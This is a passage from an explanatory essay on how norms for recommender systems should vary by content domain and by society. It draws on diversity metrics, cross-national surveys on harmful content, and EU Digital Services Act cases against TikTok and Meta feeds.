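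A divergence also has no direction. A list that gives the opposition 88 per cent is as far from equal shares as one that gives it 12 per cent. This is a problem for the critical model, which calls for a high divergence in alternative voices. A list with no minority speakers could also diverge strongly from the available articles. An editor would therefore have to look at the shares as well as the score.

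Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on MSN News data collected from a million users in autumn 2019. They compared four neural recommenders with a list of the most popular articles and a random order. On fragmentation, the neural recommenders scored between 0.88 and 0.90, and the random order scored 0.94. The neural recommenders also had lower activation scores, and the researchers infer from both results that these systems would better suit a broadcaster with participatory aims. The advantage is only relative, because a fragmentation of 0.88 out of 1 still means that two readers' lists have little in common.

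The political viewpoints in the random order also diverged most from those in the available articles, with a score of 0.26 compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the neural systems. This is surprising, because a random draw should resemble the pool it comes from. Short lists are noisy under these weights, since the first of ten articles carries about a third of the total weight, but this is true of every system in the test. Vrijenhoek and colleagues decline to recommend a random feed to critical newsrooms, even though it scored highest.

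The labels are weaker than the mathematics. The software counted a speaker as a minority voice if it detected the person's name but could not link it to a Wikipedia page. This would include a fisherman giving his first interview, but also a wealthy company director who avoids publicity. The metrics also treat all parties as equally different from each other, so replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

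### When people dispute the purpose

The existence of four models is an objection to the argument, because designers can't use the purpose of news to choose norms if people disagree about what that purpose is. The dispute also extends beyond the four models. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders has drawn mostly on liberal and deliberative theories and has wrongly ignored agonism, a school of thought that sees conflict as a lasting part of democratic politics. Smaller services have similar disputes. Starke and colleagues report on a digital archive for historians where the editors want varied material to be visible, while the researchers who use it want results relevant to their own work.

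Vrijenhoek and colleagues reply that no model is inherently better than the others and that each media company should choose one that fits its mission. This is practical, but it lets the company decide part of what the domain was supposed to determine.

The domain still narrows the choice a good deal. Letting an advertiser decide which political story comes first is unacceptable under all four models. Helberger's liberal model forbids intentionally excluding an opinion, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2024) say that even a critical recommender should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories. The same questions also matter under all four models. For example, how much room the opposition should get is a serious question for a news feed but makes little sense for a playlist.

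Disagreement is also easier to tolerate if readers have several feeds to choose from. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) urges regulators to foster an environment where multiple recommender systems can coexist. The theoretical dispute can stay open in a city that has both a liberal tabloid app and a deliberative public broadcaster. Where most people get their news from one platform, its owner's choice of model affects nearly everyone, and the company's own mission is a much weaker justification for that choice.

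### Moving a feed towards a target

Once editors have chosen a model, engineers have to change the feed. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that lets editors set a target distribution, such as 50 mentions of one party for every 50 of another. The software includes a participatory algorithm, which gives all users a shared set of articles on key issues, and a deliberative one, which gives viewpoints equal exposure.

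A newer method adjusts an existing recommender without retraining it. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, start from the probability that a given reader will click on each article. They add up these probabilities over all readers to find what share each category of news receives. The adjustment then multiplies the probability of each article by a ratio:

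new probability ∝ old probability × (target share of its category ÷ current share of its category)

Suppose crime receives 30 per cent and the editors want 15, while politics receives 20 and they want 30. The software multiplies the number for every crime article by 0.5 and for every politics article by 1.5. For a keen reader of crime stories, a crime article at 0.6 and a politics article at 0.2 both become 0.3. For a reader who had each at 0.3, they become 0.15 and 0.45. The software then rescales each reader's numbers so that they add up to 1. The first reader still gets more crime than the second, so the method shifts the whole readership while keeping differences between people. A separate setting controls the strength of the adjustment.

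The derivation assumes that the readers and articles within each category stay in the same proportions as the category grows or shrinks. In practice, the method also holds the mix of readers fixed, so the result only approximates the target.

Kruse and colleagues tested it on data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, with more than a million users and 125,000 articles. They used two targets, an editorial one that copied the mix of categories in editors' curated lists of candidate articles and a uniform one that gave every category the same share. They compared the method with CaliRec, an older technique that builds each reader's list item by item to match a target.

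CaliRec brought individual readers' top ten articles far closer to both targets than the new method did. For the editorial target, it reduced the average divergence per reader from 3.80 to 0.50, while the version of the new method that always picks the highest-scoring articles reduced it only to 3.42. (This is a different measure of divergence, which can exceed 1.) But when the researchers combined all readers' lists, the new method came closer to the editorial target, though CaliRec was still closer to the uniform one.

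What counts as success depends on the purpose of the feed. If half the readers see only politics and half see only sport, the total may look balanced while nobody has a balanced feed. A liberal newsroom may accept that, but a participatory newsroom wants each citizen to see the main topics, so matching the target for the readership as a whole is not enough.

The recommenders also predicted clicks more accurately under the editorial target, and generally less accurately under the uniform one. Following editorial norms therefore need not reduce engagement, at least in this test. But the clicks came from lists that editors had already curated, which may have favoured the editorial target, and Kruse and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a live site. Treating all categories equally also needs a justification. The uniform target gives music as much room as news, which no theory of democracy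 seems to require.

### Films, books and music

*Commonality in Recommender Systems* argues that culture has a public purpose too. Its reasoning is similar to Walzer's in that it treats the distribution of cultural content as having its own norms, as criminal justice and lending do. The paper takes its norms for culture from public service broadcasters such as the BBC, which aim to address everyone and to offer varied work. The hope is that people who encounter the same unfamiliar films and books will understand each other better.

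Their metric, commonality, measures how far a recommender makes a whole population familiar with categories of work that would otherwise be neglected. Human editors who answer to a wider community choose the categories, such as films from outside the West. Suppose two services each devote 10 per cent of their recommendations to such films. One gives every user one in ten, while the other gives a tenth of its users nothing else and the rest none. The average is the same for both, but commonality is high only for the first. In tests on films, music and books, the metric did not correlate with existing measures of usefulness, diversity or fairness, so it measures something different. Its results stayed consistent when the researchers changed the editorial policy or removed some of the labels.

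These tests show that the metric works as a measurement, but not that shared exposure to films makes people more tolerant. Many listeners would also deny that their playlist has a civic purpose. The case for using the metric is strongest for a public broadcaster, which has accepted a civic mission, and weaker for a commercial service whose customers pay to hear what they like.

Even a commercial music service has obligations to people other than its listeners. Listeners' enjoyment has to come first, since it is why they open the app. But musicians depend on the ranking for income and reputation, and *De-centering the (Traditional) User* points out that an operator who favours popular artists for profit may keep lesser-known ones from finding an audience. It also lists songwriters, labels and concert venues among those affected. The article quotes Spotify, which says that it puts listener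 satisfaction first but that commercial considerations, such as the cost of content, may influence its recommendations.

A suitable rule for ranking music is to choose the less-heard artist when a listener would probably enjoy two songs about equally. The listener risks little, because a disappointing song lasts about three minutes and she can skip it. The same rule would be dangerous for medical advice, because giving every author a turn would mean recommending incompetent ones.

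### Job openings

Fair access is the most important norm in job recommendation, because an opening can change someone's life and people who never see it can't apply. Stray and colleagues warn that a job recommender may discriminate if it ignores how it distributes openings among legally protected groups. This discrimination can be unintentional. If women have clicked less often on engineering posts, perhaps because few such posts welcomed them, a system that ranks by predicted clicks will show women fewer of these posts and then record fewer clicks from them.

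Non-discrimination in job recommendation should therefore be a constraint on the ranking rather than another weight in the score. Suppose women make up 40 per cent of the qualified people on a site but only 20 per cent of those who see an engineering post. A bonus for showing the post to women might raise their share, but a large enough difference in predicted clicks would still outweigh the bonus. A constraint would require the share to stay near 40 per cent and let the system rank by relevance within that limit. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* gives a legal reason for using a constraint. Government agencies that enforce non-discrimination are stakeholders in job recommendation, and the operator must meet their requirements.

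The operator still has to decide who is qualified, often from records of past hiring that may be biased. To check the distribution, it also has to know users' sex or ethnicity, which people may have good reasons not to share with a job site.

### Health information

For health content, accuracy comes first. Popularity is poor evidence that a treatment works, and the people who most want to believe in a cure are often the least able to judge it. A recommender should therefore exclude posts that contradict good medical evidence before ranking, however many people would share them.

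Accurate content can also harm vulnerable people, such as the user described earlier who has an eating disorder and asks for dieting videos. Protecting her conflicts with another norm in the same domain, privacy, because the system would have to infer that she is ill. Stray and colleagues note that privacy suggests a platform should not try to infer whether a user has a particular disease, even where early information might help. Contextual integrity explains why people object to such inferences. They tell a doctor about an illness so that the doctor can treat it, but an entertainment company that deduces the illness from viewing habits did not get the information on those terms.

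The operator could get around the conflict by limiting how many dieting videos anyone sees in a row. This protects people at risk without identifying them. It also inconveniences athletes and dietitians, who have good reasons to watch many, and if they could switch the limit off, so could users who are ill. The operator could reduce the inconvenience by applying the limit only to recommended videos, not to search results.

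### Shopping and food

A shop's customers want something that suits their needs at a fair price. The shop wants to sell, which is legitimate, and Stray and colleagues observe that direct optimisation for profit is most developed in online shopping. The two aims diverge when the shop tries to increase the average purchase size, a goal that *De-centering the (Traditional) User* notes customers need not share. A reasonable rule is to rank products by how well they match what the buyer is looking for, and to use profit margin only to break ties. This rule is less demanding than the one for health information because buyers know that a shop is selling and can compare prices elsewhere.

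Stray and colleagues mention that product recommendations could also shift behaviour on a large scale, with economic, environmental or social consequences. Individual buyers' satisfaction doesn't measure these effects, so an operator who cares about them has to add a separate term to the recommender's objective, for example one that favours products that last longer.

Food recommendations concern both shopping and health. NORMalize asks whether to favour healthy recipes or local and fresh ingredients. The answer depends on what the operator says the service is for. A hospital's meal planner should put health first, while an app for keen cooks can let them choose, as long as it doesn't hide an allergen.

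### Values that hold in every domain

The allergen example raises another objection. Honesty about danger seems to matter everywhere, as do privacy, safety and freedom from discrimination. If the most important values hold in every domain, perhaps designers need one good set of norms rather than a separate set for each kind of content.

This is partly right, because general norms limit how any domain may pursue its purpose. A music service may not refuse to recommend songs by black artists, and explaining why requires no theory about the purpose of music. A job site could not excuse discrimination by proving that it fills vacancies faster. Step 4 of the argument should therefore say that a recommender follows the norms of its domain within those limits.

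But engineers can rarely work out what to build from the shared values alone. On a job site, for example, fairness requires that equally qualified people have the same chance of seeing an opening. In music, it concerns artists' chances of reaching listeners, and in deliberative news, it concerns how much room each viewpoint gets. A designer who applied the deliberative rule to health would have to give vaccines and quack remedies equal space. The level of privacy protection also varies. People who don't mind a shop recording which shoes they looked at may object strongly to a job site recording which illnesses they read about.

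Many values are thus common to all domains, and much of the variation appears lower down the values hierarchy, in the norms.

### A feed that mixes domains

The recommenders discussed so far each belong to one domain, but a social media feed may mix news, jokes, health advice and advertisements. Suppose four items could take the top place in someone's feed: a warning about a local flood, a comedy clip, a post claiming that a herbal tea cures high blood pressure, and an advertisement for a blood-pressure monitor.

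Ranking by predicted engagement alone might put the clip first and the tea post second. Applying each domain's own norms gives a better result. The tea post fails the accuracy condition for health, so the system should leave it out. The flood warning belongs near the top under all the models of news, including the liberal one, in which the media should still raise the alarm in a crisis. The advertisement needs a clear label, and under contextual integrity the system must not select it by inferring from the person's reading that she has high blood pressure. The clip has to be funny and not cruel.

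Sorting items into domains is hard because one item can belong to several. The tea post might come from a comedian, or from an influencer whom the manufacturer pays, in which case it is entertainment, advertising and health advice at once. An operator that applied only the norms of the main domain would encourage people to disguise advertisements as jokes. It is safer to apply the norms of every domain an item belongs to. A joke about tea that no one would take seriously makes no medical claim, so it need not meet the standard for health, but a funny video in which someone sincerely recommends that viewers stop taking their tablets should. Classifiers will get some of these cases wrong, and a strict rule will catch some harmless satire.

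After these checks, the operator still has to decide how many jokes to show for each piece of news. Accuracy is a reason to prefer one health post to another, and humour is a reason to prefer one clip to another, but neither helps decide whether a good clip should come before a good article. The argument from purpose helps little here unless the feed as a whole has a single purpose, but people use the same feed to follow friends, pass the time and find out what is happening.

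A single engagement score hides this decision. It counts a laugh, a worried click and an angry comment as amounts of the same thing, so the qualities that make comedy successful also determine how much health advice and news people see. This resembles the pattern Walzer described, in which success in one sphere brings command over others. Operators can avoid it, as they often do with advertising. Stray and colleagues note that advertisements and other content are often selected by separate recommenders with different objectives. An operator could likewise rank news, health and entertainment separately, then combine the lists in fixed or adjustable proportions. Someone would still have to set the proportions, but other people could see and dispute them.

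Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI assistants with a very broad scope should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant. A feed that followed this ideal would show the mix of content a considerate helper would choose for the user, given what she came for and the interests of others. This standard is helpful for deciding what a feed owes its user, but it's less clear what a good assistant owes to a musician hoping for listeners or a town that needs people to read its flood warnings.

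Printed newspapers faced a simpler version of the problem of applying different standards to different content. They carried crosswords, recipes and advertisements alongside the news, and their editors used sections, labels and a front page to keep these apart. A reader who turned straight to the crossword didn't change what appeared on page one, but in a feed ranked by engagement, often choosing puzzles can push the news further down.

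## What differs between societies, and what they share

A printed newspaper usually served one town or country, whereas Facebook applied one set of rules to all its users. It had 2.7 billion users and supported 111 languages when *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) compared what people in eight countries think of harmful posts. If people in different societies expect different things of a feed, one set of rules or weights will suit some of them better than others.

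Researchers have measured some of these differences, mostly by asking people which posts they find harmful or offensive and whether a platform should remove them. The answers are therefore more directly relevant to eligibility rules and penalties than to ranking harmless posts.

### Three meanings of "different values"

Saying that Brazilians and Americans have different values could mean three things. People in one society may hold a value that people in the other don't. They may hold the same values but rank them differently, and so resolve a conflict between free speech and safety differently. Or they may apply a shared value differently, as when both disapprove of indecency but only one considers a bare shoulder indecent.

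Each of these calls for a different change to a recommender. If designers have left out a value, they need to add a classifier for it and a term in the ranking score. If people rank the values differently, designers can change the weights. If people apply a value differently, engineers need new labels and rater guidelines. New weights won't help in that case, because a heavier penalty on indecency still falls on the wrong pictures if the classifier learned from people who see nothing wrong with bare shoulders.

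### How people rank harms

Jiang and colleagues recruited 1,696 adult Facebook users, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. They took 66 kinds of harmful content from platforms' rules and showed each participant a random 33. For each kind, participants said how much the person who posted it should be fined and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled each person's answers to a common range, averaged the two amounts and ranked the harms for each country.

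No two countries' rankings were the same, but even the least similar pair, Egypt and Vietnam, agreed a good deal, with a correlation of 0.63. The most similar pair, India and the Philippines, had a correlation of 0.89. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the disagreement. The median ranks, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least, show where the countries diverged.

| Topic | Country that ranked it most severe | Country that ranked it least severe |
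|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as children | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
| Financial harm | Vietnam, 15 | Egypt, 22 |
| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 |
| Sexual content | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |
| Violence | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Regulated goods, such as drugs | Vietnam, 23 | Egypt, 48.5 |
| Spam and abuse of the platform | Indonesia and Vietnam, 56.5 | Egypt and Turkey, 61.5 |

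The countries agreed most about the gravest and mildest harms and least about those in between. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a harm can rank first or last overall only if most countries rank it near that end. Which harms each country put at the two ends is better evidence of agreement. In every country, the six worst harms included at least one harm to vulnerable groups, and most of the six were mass-scale harms. Clickbait ranked last in six countries and second to last in the other two.

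Countries sometimes agreed on a broad topic but not on its details. The sexualisation of minors was one of two harms whose rank differed by 45 places between countries, the widest gap in the survey. People may agree that children need protection but disagree about which posts harm them, or they may have understood the description of this harm differently.

Ranks are also a poor basis for setting penalties, because judged severity rose exponentially with rank, and at different rates in the two countries. Moving up ten places raised severity by about a third in the American answers, but by only about 16 per cent in the Indian ones. Judged severity also depended on how the question was asked. When Americans rated how upsetting each harm was on a five-point scale, images of child exploitation scored 1.9 times as high as clickbait. When they named sums of money, the ratio was almost 15. The five-point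 scale stops at "extremely upsetting", so an engineer who took penalties from it would set them far too low for the gravest harms.

Each harm received only about 100 ratings per country, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

### How people judge offensive comments

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) studied a narrower question in more countries. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, they recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each participant rated 40 items, nearly all of them real social media comments, from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive).

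Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, and in Latin America, at 1.13. They were lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of East and South-East Asian countries that included China. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, meaning the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many ratings even a small difference can be significant. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is less than a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings are spread.

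Davani and colleagues also estimated that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Differences between countries accounted for 2.9 per cent and differences between regions for 0.7 per cent, so individual differences explained about eleven times as much of the variation as the other two combined.

Moral outlook explained a little of the individual variation. After rating the comments, participants answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding physical or spiritual contamination). Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A country's average care score had no significant effect, although with only 21 countries the test could easily have missed one.

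A region's majority label can also hide raters' reasons. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of the data, lists comments on which the regions split most evenly. One blamed feminism for the presence of transgender athletes. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. This split does not match the usual division between liberal and conservative societies. Some raters may have labelled the comment offensive because it was hostile to transgender people, and others because it mentioned them at all. A single rater could also reverse a region's majority, because a region might have only three raters for a comment.

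### Free expression and protection from harm

Surveys on free expression show more directly how people rank two conflicting values. People in most places endorse free speech but disagree about how far it extends. Across the 35 countries in Pew Research Center's *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025), a median of 59 per cent called it very important that people can speak without censorship. The Future of Free Speech (2025), an organisation that campaigns for this freedom, found majority support in all 33 countries it surveyed, from 54 to 88 per cent across several issues. Support for allowing particular statements, such as those that insult the national flag, offend minorities or approve of homosexual relationships, was lower and more divided.

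In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" who should be punished, and asked what a platform should do about it. Each person saw a randomly chosen version, in which the target differed from the attacker in ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

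Overall, 72 per cent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend its author. Support ranged from 56 per cent in the United States to 82 per cent in France. About a fifth of all participants preferred a warning label or showing the post to fewer people, the option closest to ranking.

Before seeing the post, participants placed themselves on a scale from free speech to protection from harm. In all ten countries, people nearer the protection end were more likely to favour removal or suspension. In the United States and Sweden, the gap between people near the two ends was about 30 points, wider than the gap between the American and French averages. Theocharis and colleagues also found that people on the right were less supportive of these measures than people on the left in most countries, though not in Slovakia or South Africa.

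Societies also differed in how they applied the same standard to different victims. Americans supported removal or suspension least when the attack concerned gender (48 per cent, compared with 60 for sexual orientation), while South Africans supported it most in that case (84 per cent, compared with 76). Giving "hate speech" a single weight in each country would miss this difference in how serious people consider attacks within the category.

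A country's position can also change with the question, so one answer is not enough to label its people strict or permissive. The Technical University of Munich's *Global survey shows rejection of unrestricted freedom of expression* (2025) reports other answers from the same survey, which the university conducted with Oxford. In Slovakia, 86 per cent supported removing incitement to violence, which put it among the top three countries, but it ranked seventh of ten in support for acting against the hateful post.

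Recent international figures on news measure use more than approval. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026), based on almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that social and video networks had become the most widely used route to news. They are ahead of publishers' own news sites in 30 of the 48 markets, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Ranking rules therefore reach many readers in those markets, but those readers don't necessarily like how feeds choose their news, since people may use a feed because their friends are there.

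### The evidence for common ground

The main evidence that societies share a structure of values comes from Schwartz, whose list of values researchers used to label posts on X. As Epstein and colleagues recount, he first identified ten basic values by surveying 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version, with 19 values, drew on 6,059 people in ten countries. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides, such as personal success and concern for others, are in tension.

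If the circle holds across societies, designers can expect similar conflicts between values wherever a recommender operates. In both Jakarta and Boston, a feed full of posts about wealth and status will tend to work against concern for others. Designers cannot infer from the circle how people in either city would settle that conflict, because two societies can share the same structure of values and still have different priorities.

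The World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, is the best-known evidence about societies' priorities. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to an emphasis on self-expression. The map plots each country's average as a single point, so it doesn't show how much people within a country differ.

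These studies are good evidence that people rank and apply shared values differently, but little evidence that whole societies lack values held elsewhere. Majorities in very different countries want both free speech and protection from abuse, and people in all eight of Jiang's countries put harm to vulnerable groups among the worst harms. But the studies were unlikely to detect a value found in only one society. Schwartz was looking for values that all societies would recognise, and a questionnaire can't measure a value that its writers didn't think to ask about.

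### When the same question means different things

Answers from different countries can be compared only if people understood the question in the same way, and translation can't guarantee this. Theocharis and colleagues asked about "skin color" or an "ethnic group" rather than "race", because people in Germany and South Africa may consider that word inappropriate. This probably made the answers more comparable, but people in Greece and Brazil may still take "ethnic group" to mean different people.

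Davani and colleagues avoided translation by using English comments everywhere and recruiting only people who reported good English, so their samples from countries such as Egypt and Vietnam represent an unusual part of the population. Surprisingly, participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe ticked "I do not understand this message" for 6 per cent of items, compared with 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Perhaps people reading a second language are less willing to admit confusion, or less likely to notice an allusion they have missed.

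Half of the participants also received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in this half but mostly remained, which suggests that some of the disagreement was about what "offensive" means rather than about the comments.

People may also use rating scales differently. When Davani and colleagues grouped participants by their answers to the moral questionnaire, one group, mostly from India, sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries, agreed strongly with the statements on all six concerns. These participants may have stronger moral convictions, or be more inclined to agree with questionnaire statements in general.

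The list of questions can itself reflect one society. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their 66 harms came from rules written by companies in the urban United States, and that people elsewhere may suffer abuse that these rules don't describe. Translating the list into Hindi or Turkish doesn't add any missing harms. To find them, researchers would have to start by asking people in those places what troubles them online.

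### Averages and overlap

Suppose 100 people in each of two invented countries rate the same comment, and the average ratings are 1.20 and 0.80. That gap is about as large as the one between the highest and lowest regions in the study by Davani and colleagues.

| Rating | People in country A | People in country B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not offensive) | 48 | 61 |
| 1 | 17 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 11 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
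| 4 (extremely offensive) | 12 | 6 |
| Average | 1.20 | 0.80 |

The ratings in the two countries overlap heavily. Of the 100 people in A, 87 can each be paired with a different person in B who gave the same rating. If we pick one person at random from each country, the person from A will be more offended 40 per cent of the time and less offended 25 per cent of the time. In the remaining 35 per cent of cases, the two will give the same rating.

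Suppose an operator demotes the comment wherever a majority finds it at all offensive. It would demote the comment in A, where 52 people find it offensive, and leave it alone in B, where only 39 do. This policy would go against the judgement of 48 people in A and 39 in B, or 87 out of 200. Leaving the comment alone in both countries would go against 91. Adapting the rule to each country thus satisfies only four more people in 200, even though the two majorities disagree.

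The average is more useful for predicting totals, because a small shift in it can double the number of people at the extreme. Twice as many people in A as in B find the comment extremely offensive. If those people are the ones who report posts, A will produce about twice as many reports per user, and the operator will need more moderators there.

A designer may therefore use a country average to plan staffing, choose a starting point for new users or decide where to look more closely, but it is a poor guide to what any particular person thinks. It also doesn't show why people answered as they did, or whether an operator should follow those answers. Davani and colleagues state that even if a group is more likely to call comments offensive, it doesn't follow that moderation policies should differ for that group.

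### Country, language, religion and age

If people within a country differ so much, a country may be the wrong unit for a norm. Researchers and companies use countries partly for convenience, since survey firms recruit by country and operators can usually tell which country a user is in. But countries also have their own laws, elections and national news, so for some norms they are the natural unit.

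Language is a better unit for deciding what words mean. An insult in Arabic may offend readers in Cairo, Doha and Paris, and someone who doesn't speak Arabic can't label it well in any of those cities. But a shared language doesn't guarantee shared norms, and one country may have many languages. Jiang and colleagues surveyed India only in Hindi, which left out the many Indians who don't read it.

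Religion also crosses borders, and it is likely to matter for norms about blasphemy, modesty or images of the dead. The Future of Free Speech found some of the lowest support for free speech in Muslim-majority countries, but a comparison of countries can't show how much religion itself contributes, or what Muslims in France or Christians in Egypt think. To adapt a feed to religion, an operator would have to ask users for their faith or infer it from their behaviour, and many people would object to that inference as they would to one about illness.

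The effect of age on tolerance of speech depends on the topic. Theocharis and colleagues found that older people were more in favour of removing the hateful post. In the survey by The Future of Free Speech, older people tended to be more tolerant of criticism of the government but less tolerant of insults to the flag. A single "strictness" setting for older users would therefore not match their views on all of these topics.

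Grouping people by moral outlook seems to get closer to the cause, but the results were uneven. Davani and colleagues formed six such groups. People in one group agreed with each other more than people in any region did, but people in another agreed with each other less than with outsiders.

What people consider acceptable often depends as much on the situation as on the person. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 155,000 norms in *NORMBANK* and recorded the circumstances in which each one holds. For instance, a customer may drink coffee in a café, but a barista at work should not. These circumstances include country, setting, and a person's role, age and religion, and changing any of them can reverse the norm. The annotators all lived in the United States, so the collection is better evidence that these circumstances matter than of what people expect in other countries.

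A norm is a shared standard, so it should be defined for the group of people who share it and hold each other to it. This group can differ from one norm to the next. For example, a 20-year-old Egyptian student in Berlin might read posts in Arabic. For rules about German election news, the relevant group is people in Germany. To judge whether an Arabic post is insulting, the operator should rely on Arabic speakers, preferably including some of her age. The operator can't infer from her location or language whether she wants to see more football, but it can ask her.

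## How law and company policy bring regional norms into ranking

Legislators usually decide by territory whose norms apply. An Egyptian student in Berlin comes under German and EU law whatever language she reads, and her cousin in Shanghai comes under Chinese law. Such laws may keep items out of a recommender's candidate pool, forbid the use of a signal, change a default setting or require a new button on the screen.

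The main legal regimes differ in how much they prescribe. EU law mostly regulates how companies design and explain their rankings. Chinese law also names values that a ranking must promote. In the United States, the Constitution limits what any government may prescribe.

### European duties to explain, offer a choice and reduce risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, came into full effect on 17 February 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *Recommender systems*. Its rules on recommenders are meant to increase transparency, users' control over their feeds, and safety.

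Article 27, in the Council of the EU's text of the Act, requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. The norm is that people should be able to find out why they see what they see, though platforms may be able to comply without changing how they rank content. *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, reads the duty narrowly and says a platform need not list every parameter or reveal how it weights each one. A company could therefore tell users that comments matter more than likes without disclosing that a comment counts three times as much.

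Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or other characteristics. Very large platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. The text in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* also applies this duty to very large search engines. The norm behind the rule is that a person may refuse profiling and still use the service.

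The law doesn't specify what should replace the user's profile as the basis for ranking. When TikTok introduced its non-personalized option in Europe in 2023, it said the feed would show videos popular where the user lives and around the world. Switching off personalized recommendations can therefore give a user's region more influence over what they see.

An option also has little effect if people can't find it. In a complaint against YouTube, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argued that Google had made the alternative feed counter-intuitive and hard to reach. It cited Article 38, Article 27's rule that such a choice must be directly and easily accessible, and Article 25's ban on manipulative design. It also asked Google to stop nudging users back to its preferred settings. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch organisation, had already won a similar case against Meta. In October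 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

The duties on safety are broader. Under Article 34, very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and mental well-being. They must consider how their recommenders' design affects these risks. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender.

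These assessments must take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those of a single member state, so a platform might need a measure in Estonia that it doesn't need in Portugal. Article 42 also makes very large platforms publish how many moderators they assign to each official EU language.

### European cases against recommender design

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's main feed. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image.

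*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the alleged breach is TikTok's failure to assess and reduce the risk of repeated exposure to videos about sadness. Such videos are legal, and the finding does not treat any single one as a violation. The value is mental health, and the norm is roughly that a feed should not keep showing someone distressing material because she watched it before.

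The Commission also objected to how TikTok ranks videos, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. It said that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed did not sufficiently reduce how often users see similar videos, and that viewing time counts for more than users' explicit requests to see less of something. It wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

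The "not interested" button may have so little effect because of how videos are scored. Suppose a feed multiplies the share of each video that the user will probably watch by 4, then subtracts 2 if she has said she isn't interested in that kind of video.

| Video | Predicted share watched | Has she pressed "not interested"? | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 90% | Yes | 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 | −2 |
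| Gardening | 30% | No | 1.2 | 0 |

The dieting video ranks first despite her request, but the gardening video ranks first once engineers remove viewing time as a signal. A penalty of 3 would also put gardening first, but the operator would have to keep the penalty large enough to outweigh the viewing time of even the most absorbing video. However, many people never press such buttons, so a recommender that ignores how long they watch will have less information about them.

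TikTok called the EU's finding "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users already have direct and intuitive control, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

The Commission made three other preliminary findings about feeds in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's addictive design, arguing that infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The remedies in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design* include screen-time breaks, including at night, and a modified recommender. In July the Commission found that TikTok let the feed recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. It wants TikTok to stop recommending minors' posts through that feed, which would add an eligibility rule to protect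 privacy. On 10 July it made a similar finding about addictive design against Meta and asked for "less engagement-driven" recommenders (Erkul Dayanç, 2026, *EU says Meta's 'addictive' Facebook, Instagram design may breach Digital Services Act*).

The companies can respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a finding, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker mentions a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. In January 2026 the Commission also extended an existing investigation of X to cover the platform's move to a recommender that uses its AI model, Grok.

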